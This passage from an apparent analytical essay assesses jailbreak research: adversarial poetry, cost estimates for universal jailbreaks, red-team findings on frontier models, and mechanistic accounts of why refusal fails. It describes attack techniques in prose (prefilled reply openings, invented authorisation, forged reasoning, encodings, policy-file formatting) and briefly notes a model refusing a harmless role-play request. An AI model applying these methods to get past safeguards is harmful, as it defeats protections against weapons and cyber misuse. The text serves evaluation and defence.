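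The evidence of breadth across models is weaker than Bisconti and colleagues claim. They write that poetry bypasses safety mechanisms "across all evaluated models" and that the problem is "structural rather than provider-specific". But Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe replies to about 27 of the prose requests and only about 7 of the verse ones, a drop too large to attribute to chance. Verse raised the rate of unsafe replies by an average of 62 percentage points for DeepSeek's models, 7 for OpenAI's and 3 for Anthropic's. They also found that a model's provider predicted its vulnerability better than its size did. If two of the nine companies largely avoided the problem, it can't be the fundamental limit of current training methods that the abstract suggests.

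Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed on 45% of the hand-written poems, which is a reason not to dismiss the problem for those two companies. Either skilled poets can write much more effective poems than R1 generates, or the researchers selected poems that happened to work. Testing newly written poems, with no selection, would distinguish these explanations.

The threshold matters here too. Suppose that a technique counts as universal for a model if it succeeds on a given share of requests. The study's tables then give these counts:

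| Share of requests required | Models meeting it, hand-written poems | Models meeting it, converted requests |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| 75% | 12 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| 90% | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

At FAR.AI's threshold of 75%, poetry would be a universal jailbreak for 12 models, about half the total, with the hand-written poems, but for almost none with the other set. Three of the 12 scored exactly 75% (15 of 20 poems), so one more refusal from each would have reduced the count to 9.

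The grading adds some uncertainty. The rubric counts "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the reply contains nothing an attacker could use. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested. Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between the judges and people but give no figure for it. For grading errors to produce the 35-point rise, the judges would have to err far more often on replies to poems than on replies to prose. That seems unlikely, though a reply that answers a metaphor with another metaphor is harder to grade.

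The study also contradicts itself in places. Its text gives the success rate of the hand-written poems against Claude models as 45% to 55%, while its table lists 10%, 35% and 45%. Verse raised success rates by up to 18 times according to the abstract, but by up to three times according to the introduction.

Another overstated claim is that "stylistic variation alone" defeats the safeguards. R1 may have changed more than the style when it rewrote the requests, for instance by making the final instruction clearer or hiding the purpose. A control group of requests that R1 had rewritten in prose would have helped to separate these effects. (Why restyled requests get past safeguards is a question about causes, and needs experiments of a different kind.)

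The study also compares poetry with MLCommons' own jailbreaks and concludes that poetry has a larger effect. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, found that its jailbreaks raised the unsafe rate from about 20% to 40%, while poetry raised it from 8% to 43%. The final rates are almost the same, so the larger effect comes mostly from poetry's lower starting rate. But different judges labelled the two sets of responses, and Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not be equivalent. The difference in the starting rates suggests that they are not.

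Other testers can't rerun the 20 poems, because the researchers withheld them. They could repeat the larger test with a different model writing the verse, which would show how much the results depend on R1. *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) takes up the technique in a language that Bisconti and colleagues did not test. It describes the original as a preprint not yet peer reviewed, and links its results to the older idea that safeguards fail to recognise harmful intent outside ordinary instructional prose. Success in Portuguese would be evidence that the technique is broad but would not confirm the original rates, which depend on R1's English verse and on one panel of judges.

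Even a perfect replication would leave the safety architecture largely untested. Bisconti and colleagues used each provider's default settings and say their study does not assess filters applied after the model answers. They also used single prompts and did not retest after the developers had a chance to respond.

### Search cost

The UK institute measures how many hours of expert work it takes to find a universal jailbreak. In July 2026, FAR.AI tried to estimate the financial cost of finding one.

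Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from public sources. These include fictional settings, false claims of authority and ways of encoding text. Combining them gives more than 100 million possible attacks, or variants. The researchers generated 1,000 variants at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They then tried all 1,500 on each model in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

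Running every variant on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three rounds. For each field, they first tried every variant on eight requests and kept those that succeeded on at least four. They tried the remaining variants on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. They then ran the variants that were left on all 72 requests in the field and counted those that succeeded on at least 75% as universal.

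| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random variants | Universal, of 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,200 |

The totals are 448 for Grok and 249 for Gemini. Luck can't explain these results, even though the final 72 requests included the 32 from the earlier rounds. The comparison is also fairer than most, because FAR.AI tested all four models with the same variants and the same judge. The main difference in settings put the two models that resisted, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, at a disadvantage. FAR.AI ran them with less reasoning in the first round, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak.

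Many of the variants share building blocks, so one patch could stop dozens of them. The totals, 448 for one system and 249 for the other, therefore overstate the number of separate flaws. The expert's variants did best in the same fields as the random ones, which suggests to Timm and colleagues that the expert was exploiting the same weak points more efficiently.

On Grok, 77% of the expert's variants were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. An attacker with similar experience would need to try only one or two variants on average, and so would spend less than $58 on queries. For anyone else, $58 is too low because it leaves out the work of building FAR.AI's tools.

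The $58 is the total spent on the random search of Grok, which must have been about $3,700, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found. An appendix gives a more careful estimate for an attacker who stops at the first success. It multiplies the price of a query by the number of variants the attacker has to try and the number of queries per variant, and corrects for near-duplicate variants. The resulting cost is $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the field. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no jailbreaks.

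FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok "across every domain we tested". But according to the full report, no universal jailbreak for Grok worked in biology, and those found by random search tended to work in only one field. The post also describes cyber as Grok's weakest field, at $24. By the appendix's method, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four fields in which the search succeeded, so the dollar figures can't show where Grok is weakest.

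The estimated cost of breaking a model depends on more than its safeguards. If a company doubled the price of its model, the estimate would double. Surprisingly, a stricter definition of "universal" lowers the estimate. The attacker in the calculation has to confirm that each promising variant meets the threshold, which takes about 142 queries at a threshold of 60% but only 25 at 90%. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the cost estimates, since it stayed the same at every threshold from 60% to 90%.

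The test was stricter than it looks because the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, undercounted successes. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 replies, they found that it had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If these errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to record a 75% success rate, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. However, FAR.AI did not check whether the replies were accurate, so some replies counted as successes may have been detailed but wrong.

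### What finding none rules out

None of the 1,000 random variants succeeded, so by the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of variants are universal. Out of 100 million variants, up to about 300,000 could still work against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

The $14,200 figure comes from the same limit. If 0.3% of variants were universal, an attacker would need to try about 333 on average to find one, which FAR.AI estimates would cost $14,200. Timm and colleagues write that if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident that an attacker "will have to spend at least" this much. That claim is too strong, because the limit applies to the average cost. At a rate of 0.3%, an attacker has a 26% chance of finding a universal jailbreak among the first 100 variants, for less than a third of the money.

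The report also gives the same floor of $14,200 for all four models in biology, although their queries presumably differ in price. This figure seems to be a general cap rather than an estimate for each model. The claim that costs varied "over a hundredfold" compares this cap with Grok's $58. If both figures are calculated with the appendix's method, the ratio is about 70 to 140 for Grok and about 25 to 45 for Gemini. These are still large differences, and the true ratios could be larger because $14,200 is only a lower limit.

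The zero for Fable 5 is a result for Anthropic's whole service. When FAR.AI sent its requests without any jailbreak, the service blocked all of them before the model wrote anything. The report gives no results for harmless requests, so it can't show how much of Fable 5's resistance comes from filtering that also blocks legitimate users.

FAR.AI also excluded all attacks that learn from the target's replies because they cost too much to run on so many requests, though it acknowledges that they can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced one of these excluded methods, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking that "generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems".

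Tests of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much the kind of search matters. According to OpenAI's system card of 9 July, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round, often within hours. Some let the model work through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits, without seeming to make it less capable. FAR.AI tested the same model in the week of 13 July and found nothing.

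These results are compatible because the two teams searched for bypasses differently. The institute could see the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the classifiers' verdicts as they happened, and could use all of this to improve its next attempt. FAR.AI sent prepared attacks through the public API and never adapted them.

The safeguards had also changed. OpenAI says that before the launch it worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the institute had reported, so FAR.AI was testing a later system. But the institute expected more red teaming to find similar jailbreaks. This is OpenAI's account of the institute's findings, though a company has little reason to exaggerate how easily testers broke its product.

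Something similar happened with the previous model, GPT-5.5. The Decoder reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. FAR.AI's later search found no universal jailbreak for that model either. OpenAI had changed the safeguards between the two tests, but the institute had not been able to verify the final version.

FAR.AI's result is more relevant to the risk from people who copy techniques from the internet, and the institute's is more relevant to the risk from well-funded groups, although the institute's testers had information that even those groups would lack. Neither result shows how much effort a bypass would take for the attacker who may matter most, a skilled one who adapts but sees only what an ordinary customer sees.

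The size of a search alone is not a good guide to whether it would find a universal jailbreak. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, the model solved 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, with the safeguards of the time switched on. People who could watch the safeguards operate seem to have found attacks at least as worrying in a few hours. A report that testers found no universal jailbreak should therefore describe who searched, for how long, what they could see and whether they could adapt.

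### A minimum standard

FAR.AI published its results together with a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. The standard requires developers to deploy reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily found jailbreak of the tested kinds can reliably get the model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

The standard is useful mainly for identifying systems that fall short. A developer whose model fails has left open attacks that other developers already block in Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a much better argument for calling an architecture weak than a list of successful prompts. Passing means much less, as FAR.AI acknowledges, because the standard covers only attacks that don't adapt. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its test of GPT-5.6 Sol within weeks of the UK institute repeatedly breaking the model.

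"Reasonable" and "reliably" are matters of judgment, and the standard doesn't specify how many universal jailbreaks are too many. Timm and colleagues say that any number above zero suggests a need for improvement. This is a sensible rule for weapons and cyberattacks, but it makes the result depend on the size of the search. If 0.1% of variants work on a model, it would probably pass a search of 100 variants and almost certainly fail a search of 5,000.

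Timm and colleagues think that the strongest systems owe their results to more than a year of work on several layers of protection. They point to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, input and output classifiers that the company deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The title of the paper on these classifiers includes the phrase "thousands of hours of red teaming". A 2026 successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, is meant to be efficient enough for everyday use, and Timm and colleagues cite it for the idea of monitoring a model's internal activity as well as its text. Their explanation is plausible, but a comparison of four finished products can't show which layer was responsible for the results.

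### New versions and patches

A jailbreak that still works on a developer's later model is stronger evidence of neglect than a newly discovered one. For example, when FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, the model refused every harmful request the researchers made directly. They then tried a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked on V4-Pro without any changes, on 100% of the requests, and took about 15 minutes of effort.

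*Security Stress Test* also describes two attacks that took longer to develop. One took 45 minutes and invents a user with special authorisation. The other took 150 minutes and inserts the beginning of the model's reply, so that the model seems to have already approved the request. Each succeeded 99.6% of the time. FAR.AI does not give the number of requests, but a rate of 99.6% requires at least 223, so the sample was not tiny.

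This test passes several of the checks for breadth. The same text worked on many requests and in every field that FAR.AI tried, including weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. People outside FAR.AI had written the text for a different version of the model. The researchers used DeepSeek's official API, so any safeguards on that service were in place, unlike in CAISI's tests of earlier DeepSeek models. They also report that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

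FAR.AI concludes that DeepSeek left a known vulnerability "completely unpatched". The jailbreak was public, and trying old public jailbreaks on a new model is about the easiest test a developer can run. It is less clear whether DeepSeek knew about this one, or tried to fix it and failed. Either way, the flaw is hard to correct because DeepSeek released the weights. It can add a filter to its own service or publish a better model, but it can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

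A new version can also improve in one field and get worse in others. Ten of the expert's variants were universal in biology for Grok 4.3, and none of them were for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the newer model had at least as many universal jailbreaks as the older one. Someone who tested only biology would have reported that xAI had fixed the problem. Davies also found only a weak correlation between how capable models are and how well they resist jailbreaks, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation.

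OpenAI tested its best automated jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol on the CyberGym tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. The jailbreak therefore did not noticeably reduce the model's abilities, and the drop to a 10% success rate with blocking on was due to the safeguards. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the rate fell to 0%.

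That is good evidence that OpenAI stopped this attack. To find out whether it fixed the underlying weakness, testers would have to write new versions of the jailbreak that rely on the same idea, and try them on tasks that OpenAI did not use while developing the patch. If most of the new versions fail, the patch is probably general. If they succeed as often as the original once did, OpenAI has only blocked one version, and the next tester is likely to find another that works.

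## Finding which safeguard failed and why

To fix the weakness that a jailbreak exposes, a developer has to know its cause, which the transcript rarely shows. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write malware, then writes it when a tester presents the request as a scene in a novel. The developer may never have trained the model to refuse requests framed as fiction. The model may have detected the harm but followed the request anyway, because its training also rewards following instructions. It may have treated the request as harmless fiction. An input classifier may have missed the request, or the tester may have used a service that had no classifier. The provider may also allow such requests on purpose, so that novelists can use the chatbot for their work.

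All of these would produce the same transcript, but they need different repairs, and the last may need none. Testers can narrow the possibilities by finding which layer failed and then testing explanations for the failure.

### Locating the layer

The tester should record the product and model version, the access route (such as an app, the developer's API or a copy of the weights), the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and which classifiers were on when the prompt was sent.

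Seemingly trivial details, such as prompt formatting, can change the result. Chat models expect special formatting markers after the user's message. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing these markers lowered the rate at which three open-weight models refused a set of harmful requests: from 100% to 85% for Llama 2, 98% to 81% for Qwen2 and 96% to 59% for Llama 3. Someone who runs a model privately with faulty formatting could therefore report a weakness that the model doesn't have in normal use.

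The tester also needs a list of the layers that might have acted. Besides refusal training and the input and output classifiers, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists defences that rewrite the input, intervene while the model is generating its reply, or revise the reply afterwards. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) observes that jailbreak research typically targets only the model's training and ignores the filters around it, and proposes counting an attack as successful only if it both gets past the filters and draws a harmful reply. That is the right rule for judging a whole system, but to find the layer that failed, the tester needs a separate result for each layer.

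Here is an invented example. A tester sends the same 100 harmful requests in plain wording and in a restyled version, first to the model alone and then to the full system with its classifiers on. These are the numbers of successful attacks:

| | Plain requests | Restyled requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 | 60 |
| Full system | 1 | 8 |

The model's refusal training doesn't carry over to the new style. Restyling the same requests raised the number of successes from 5 to 60. The Wilson interval for the restyled requests runs from 50% to 69%, so the true rate is far above 5%.

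The full system failed much less often than the model alone. If the same 60 requests would have drawn harmful replies in both runs, the classifiers stopped 52 of them. Testing only the model and reporting its failure rate as the system's would have overstated the system's rate more than sevenfold. But a test of the full system that used only plain requests would have found one failure and missed the flaw in the refusal training.

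Restyling also seems to help requests get past the full system. If the one request that succeeded in plain form is among the 8 that succeeded when restyled, then seven requests succeeded only when restyled and none succeeded only when plain. Chance would produce a split that lopsided less than 2% of the time. This doesn't settle whether an 8% success rate makes the architecture weak.

The classifiers stopped 52 of 60 harmful replies to restyled requests and 4 of 5 to plain ones. Five replies are too few for a comparison, so the table can't show whether restyling works against the classifiers as well as against the model.

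To find out which classifier is blocking the requests, the tester would switch them on one at a time. Suppose that 20 of the 60 restyled requests still succeed with only the input classifier on, and 24 with only the output classifier on. If the two classifiers miss requests independently, together they should let through 60 × 20/60 × 24/60 = 8, the same number as the full system did. If the full system had let through 18, the output classifier would have added almost nothing, because it would have caught only 2 of the 20 requests that the input classifier missed. Anthropic would need this kind of test to support its statement that bypassing one layer doesn't bypass the others.

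Usually only the provider can switch safety layers off. OpenAI ran a jailbroken GPT-5.6 Sol with blocking on and off, and DeepSeek tested R1 with and without its filter. An outsider can sometimes approximate this comparison by running a model's published weights privately and sending the same requests to the provider's service, provided both use the same version.

An outsider who sees only the replies may not be able to tell a refusal by the model from a block by a classifier. For example, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* describes Fable 5's empty replies as the model declining to engage, though a classifier could also have produced them.

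Monitoring is even harder to observe, because it acts after the conversation. If nothing happens to the tester's account, the monitoring may have missed the conversation, or an analyst may have recognised a test and ignored it. The tester can't tell which without the provider's logs.

### Testing an explanation

An explanation of a jailbreak should state a mechanism and predict something that rival explanations don't. The tester can then compare the attack with a matched control, a version that differs only in the feature that supposedly matters. If the prediction holds, the tester should then change the suspected cause and see whether the failure disappears.

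*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes a good matched control. Some jailbreaks include text that imitates the model's own reasoning and concludes that the request is acceptable. This text might work because its argument persuades the model, or because the model trusts anything that resembles its own reasoning. The researchers replaced the plausible arguments with absurd ones and left the rest of the attack unchanged. On average, the absurd arguments worked as well as the plausible ones.

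That is strong evidence against the first explanation. It supports the second but doesn't prove it, because any mechanism that ignores the quality of the argument would produce the same result. For example, the model's safety training may never have included forged reasoning.

Intervening on the cause takes more work, since it usually means retraining a model. Cisco's conjecture about DeepSeek R1 never got this test.

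A repair also needs testing against new jailbreaks of the same kind and harmless requests in the same style. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) found that Anthropic's Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play jailbreak tried, but it also refused a harmless role-play request, and other kinds of jailbreak still worked. Anthropic seems to have trained the model to refuse a style of prompt. A test that used only harmful role-play requests would make that repair look completely successful.

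### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks that researchers still cite. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against the third. The second is mismatched generalization. Safety training covers a much narrower range of text than the rest of a model's training, so the model can understand some requests it never learned to refuse.

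To test the first idea, Wei and colleagues sent 32 harmful requests, based on the developers' red teaming, to GPT-4 and graded the replies by hand. An attack that told the model to begin its reply with an agreeable phrase succeeded on 7 requests, compared with 2 when the model was told to begin with a neutral greeting. Another attack, which told the model not to use the usual language of refusal, succeeded on 8 requests, and on none when its instructions were reversed.

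The second control is convincing. If all the differences favour the attack, the split is 8 to 0, which chance would produce less than one time in 100. The first control is weaker. At best, five requests succeeded only with the agreeable opening, which chance would produce about one time in 16. On Claude v1.3 the agreeable opening never worked.

These controls show that the content of the instructions mattered, at least for the second attack, but not that it mattered because training objectives conflicted. An attack that dictates the start of a reply would also succeed if safety training affected little besides the start of the reply, and that is a separate defect that needs a different remedy.

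Mismatched generalization makes a more distinctive prediction. If a model fails because it can read a disguised request that its safety training didn't cover, a weaker model that can't read the disguise should not fail. When Wei and colleagues put the requests into a standard text encoding, GPT-4 gave prohibited answers to 11 of the 32. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a prohibited answer to only one and unclear replies to 29, mostly because it couldn't follow the encoded text. The two models differed in other ways, but few rival explanations predict that the less capable model would be safer.

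Even this example seems to involve more than one mechanism. The 11 successes came when both the request and the reply were encoded. Encoding only the request produced 3, and encoding only the reply produced 2. If a gap in coverage were the whole explanation, encoding the request alone should have worked nearly as well as encoding both. Wei and colleagues suggest that the part of the reply already written also influences whether the model refuses. A difference of one success in 32 can't support their conclusion that encoding the request matters more than encoding the reply.

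Wei and colleagues also used their two ideas to design attacks, then tried the best ones on 317 new requests. The strongest combination of techniques succeeded on 93% of them against GPT-4, and a slightly different one on 89% against Claude v1.3. This shows that the ideas helped find jailbreaks, but it is weaker evidence that they are correct, since an attack can work for reasons its designer didn't have in mind. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm the ideas only indirectly, because they had no access to the models' training.

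Later work has not settled why these failures occur. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the reasons "insufficiently understood". *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining techniques that a model resists individually, hypothesizing that the combination falls outside what safety training covered. But a combination could also succeed without any gap in coverage, because each technique makes a refusal slightly less likely. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training the model on some combinations and testing whether it then resists others.

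Simple disguises have become much less effective since 2023. In the AI4I study, encodings and other fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco concludes that the remaining vulnerability is "contextual, not lexical". Extending safety training to cover known disguises would explain the decline, but so would better classifiers. Franco's phrase describes which attacks still work but doesn't identify the cause.

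### Safety training that affects only the first words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) proposes more specifically that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply, so that the model starts with a refusal and then continues refusing.

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is

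P(*h* | *x*) = P(first token | *x*) × P(the rest | *x*, first token).

Training can make a harmful response very unlikely just by lowering the probability of its first token. Developers who then test the model with ordinary requests will find it safe. But if an attacker gets that token written some other way, the probability that the model writes the rest of the response may still be close to 1.

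Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with their base models. On harmful answers, the two versions' predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. Forcing the base models, which had no safety training, to begin with a refusal was enough to make them look fairly safe. Llama's rate of harmful replies fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the refusal's wording, and Gemma's fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%.

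Conversely, when the safety-trained models had to continue from the start of a harmful answer, their rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. The mechanism may still matter for newer models, since one of FAR.AI's successful attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked by supplying the beginning of the reply.

What sets this work apart from most explanations of jailbreaks is that Qi and colleagues then tried to remove the cause. They gave Llama 2 further training on 256 harmful requests, with many of the examples starting with part of a harmful answer and then switching to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness. These are the attack success rates before and after:

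| Attack | Test set | Original model | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced opening of 5 tokens | HEx-PHI | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening of 40 tokens | HEx-PHI | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix | HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised suffix | AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling settings | HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed sampling settings | MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

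Forced openings unsurprisingly succeeded less often after the extra training, which resembled that attack. The results for two other attacks are better evidence for the hypothesis. One attack adds an optimised suffix to the request, a string that a program chooses to make an agreeable opening more likely. The other changes the sampling settings, which makes unusual openings more common. The extra training imitated neither attack, but both became less effective, as the hypothesis predicts.

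The suffix attack still succeeded on 18% to 19% of requests after retraining, which suggests that it exploits other weaknesses besides shallow training. Some of the improvement may also have come from additional safety training of any kind. On average, half of the safety examples contained no harmful opening and only taught the model to refuse, and the table compares the retrained model with the original one. A better control would be a model trained on the same number of ordinary refusals.

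The retrained model was almost as helpful as the original on a general benchmark, where its win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. This result is reassuring about ordinary use, but it is weaker evidence about harmless questions that look dangerous, the ones a model is most likely to start refusing.

A second intervention avoids some of these problems. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning but strongly limited how much the first five tokens of each reply could change, the rate rose only to 4.6%. Protecting the opening should not have helped so much if the model's safety had been spread evenly through its replies.

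*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a training method that presents examples in stages with DPO, a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The staged method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as DPO between positions 20 and 100, and the model resisted forced openings better. But total suppression was also about three times as high. The model may therefore have become more resistant because its safety training was stronger everywhere, with greater depth as a by-product.

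*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal signs of harm become clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. Researchers can read these signs by inserting the formatting markers that normally open a reply and examining the model's activity at that point. So safety training may be shallow only in its effect on what the model writes, with the information that would justify a refusal still present far into the reply.

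### Recognising harm without refusing

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) looked for the mechanism of refusal inside the model. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged these activations over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and called the difference between the two averages the refusal direction. Chat models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from the activations, the models refused less often and gave unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests.

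This is strong evidence that the direction controls refusal in those models. It doesn't show that jailbreaks work by suppressing the direction, because they could prevent refusal in another way. To find out, researchers have to measure what happens to the direction during a jailbreak. They should also check that the direction behaves as expected on the new material, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does for multiple-choice and open questions.

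Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal correspond to almost unrelated directions in the activations of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They extracted one direction at the end of the user's message, where activations mostly grouped requests by whether they were harmful, and another at the end of the formatting markers that follow it, where activations grouped requests by whether the model would refuse. They were testing an assumption held by many researchers, that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness and that removing it therefore made the model represent a request as harmless.

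They then designed a test where the two directions should have opposite effects. They gave the model harmless requests and asked whether each could cause harm, so the correct answer was "No". If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, strengthening it should have changed the answer to "Yes". The model still answered "No", whereas strengthening the harmfulness direction did change the answer. The experiment separates the rival explanations unusually well because they predict different answers.

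Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to examine three kinds of jailbreak. They also turned it into a detector, which flags a request if its activations are closer to those of harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. The detector's accuracy on successful jailbreaks is therefore the share of cases in which the model still registered the request as harmful:

| Model | Optimised suffixes | Persuasion | Templates |
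|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 41.6% | 100% |
| Llama 3 | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Suffixes almost always prevented a refusal without hiding the harm from the model. Persuasion, which rewrites the request to make it sound reasonable, often also hid the harm. Templates hid it from Qwen2 nearly half the time but never from the two Llama models, so the same kind of jailbreak can work in different ways on different models.

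A simpler explanation for some of the persuasion results may be that rewriting the requests made them milder, in which case a low harmfulness score would be correct. Zhao and colleagues counted a reply as a success if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals, so they would have counted harmless answers as successes too.

The right repair depends on whether the model recognized the harm. If it did and answered anyway, a monitor that reads its activations can block the reply. Zhao and colleagues' detector caught 75% of persuasion attacks on Qwen2, against 18% for the separate classifier Llama Guard 3. If the jailbreak keeps the model from recognizing the harm, such a monitor will miss it, and the developer has to improve the model's recognition or use a different classifier.

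Newer research disputes the idea that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026) summarises work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can control it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal or non-compliance, ranging from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information. The corresponding directions were clearly different, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 on a scale where 1 means identical. With the safety direction removed, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

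Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on whether the models refused. Joad and colleagues therefore describe the directions as one control knob, with each direction producing a different style of refusal. This partly reconciles their results with those of Arditi and colleagues, though the directions would have similar effects at high strengths anyway, because the models then refuse almost everything.

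Turning the knob to increase refusals of harmful requests also increased refusals of harmless ones. A developer who fixed a jailbreak this way and tested only harmful requests would report a large improvement and miss much of the downside.

### One mechanism or several

The evidence suggests that jailbreaks do not all exploit the same defect, so fixing one defect may not stop them all. Besides the differences that Zhao and colleagues found, *NeuroBreak* (2025), which presents a tool for inspecting activity inside a model, reports that some families of attack share a failure pathway while rewritten instructions follow another. That finding comes from one expert's use of the tool in a case study, so it is suggestive at best.

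*Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) applies the same nine transformations to requests for three models and looks at how each risky reply begins. Some of the model's likely openings for the plain request may already have been risky. The reply may instead have used a likely opening that became risky only in the context of the attack. Or the attack may have produced an opening the model was unlikely to use for the plain request.

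New openings made up 75.6% of risky openings for Gemma 4 but 43.0% for its predecessor, Gemma 3. For Qwen 3.8, the largest group (56.7%) was openings that became risky only in context. These categories describe what changes in the reply but don't identify the cause in training. The differences between models show that an explanation based on one model may not apply to another, even one from the same developer.

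This is a reason for caution about restyled requests such as the poems that Bisconti and colleagues tested. A model might fail to detect the harm in a request written in verse, or it might detect the harm but not have learned to refuse it in that form. Researchers could distinguish these cases in an open-weight model by measuring the harmfulness signal for the same request in prose and in verse. The signal should be weaker for verse in the first case and about the same for both in the second. The result might well differ between models.

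### The Policy Puppetry claim

In April 2025 the AI security company HiddenLayer published a jailbreak called Policy Puppetry, which makes a request resemble a configuration or policy file. In *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues (2025) write that it exploits "a systemic weakness in how many LLMs are trained on instruction or policy ..." and is therefore "difficult to patch". Their evidence for this claim about the root cause consists of prompts that worked.

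The main evidence is a table of 21 models and products from eight companies. All 21 have a "yes" for effectiveness, three of them "with minor adjustments". The report shows example replies from seven systems. It doesn't give the number of requests, attempts or failures, so a "yes" could mean one success after many tries or success every time. The title says "all major LLMs", while the text says that a single unmodified prompt works on "almost all" of them. HiddenLayer's summary for businesses, *Universal Bypass Discovery* (Sestito, 2025), says "nearly all".

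The table is still evidence that the models have something in common. If one prompt template really worked on most of these systems, 21 unrelated flaws would be an unlikely explanation. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) similarly infers shared weaknesses from jailbreaks that transfer between models. But transfer doesn't show which weakness the models share. They all follow instructions, play roles and have safety training that covers less than their capabilities do, so either of Wei and colleagues' hypotheses would predict transfer.

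The attack's design makes it especially hard to single out policy training. The version HiddenLayer tested on the 21 systems adds role play, disguised spelling, and instructions discouraging the usual phrases of refusal to the policy format. Researchers had known since at least 2023 that each of these additions could defeat safeguards. McCauley and colleagues report that the attack works in several formats and needs no particular policy language. They take this to mean that models respond to anything they can interpret as policy, but it could equally mean that the policy format contributes very little.

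One demonstration uses a simpler version of the main attack, without the role play and disguised spelling. It got a healthcare chatbot to give medical advice after the operator had told it not to. This is some evidence that the format can override an operator's instructions, but poor evidence about safety training, because developers don't generally train models to refuse all medical questions.

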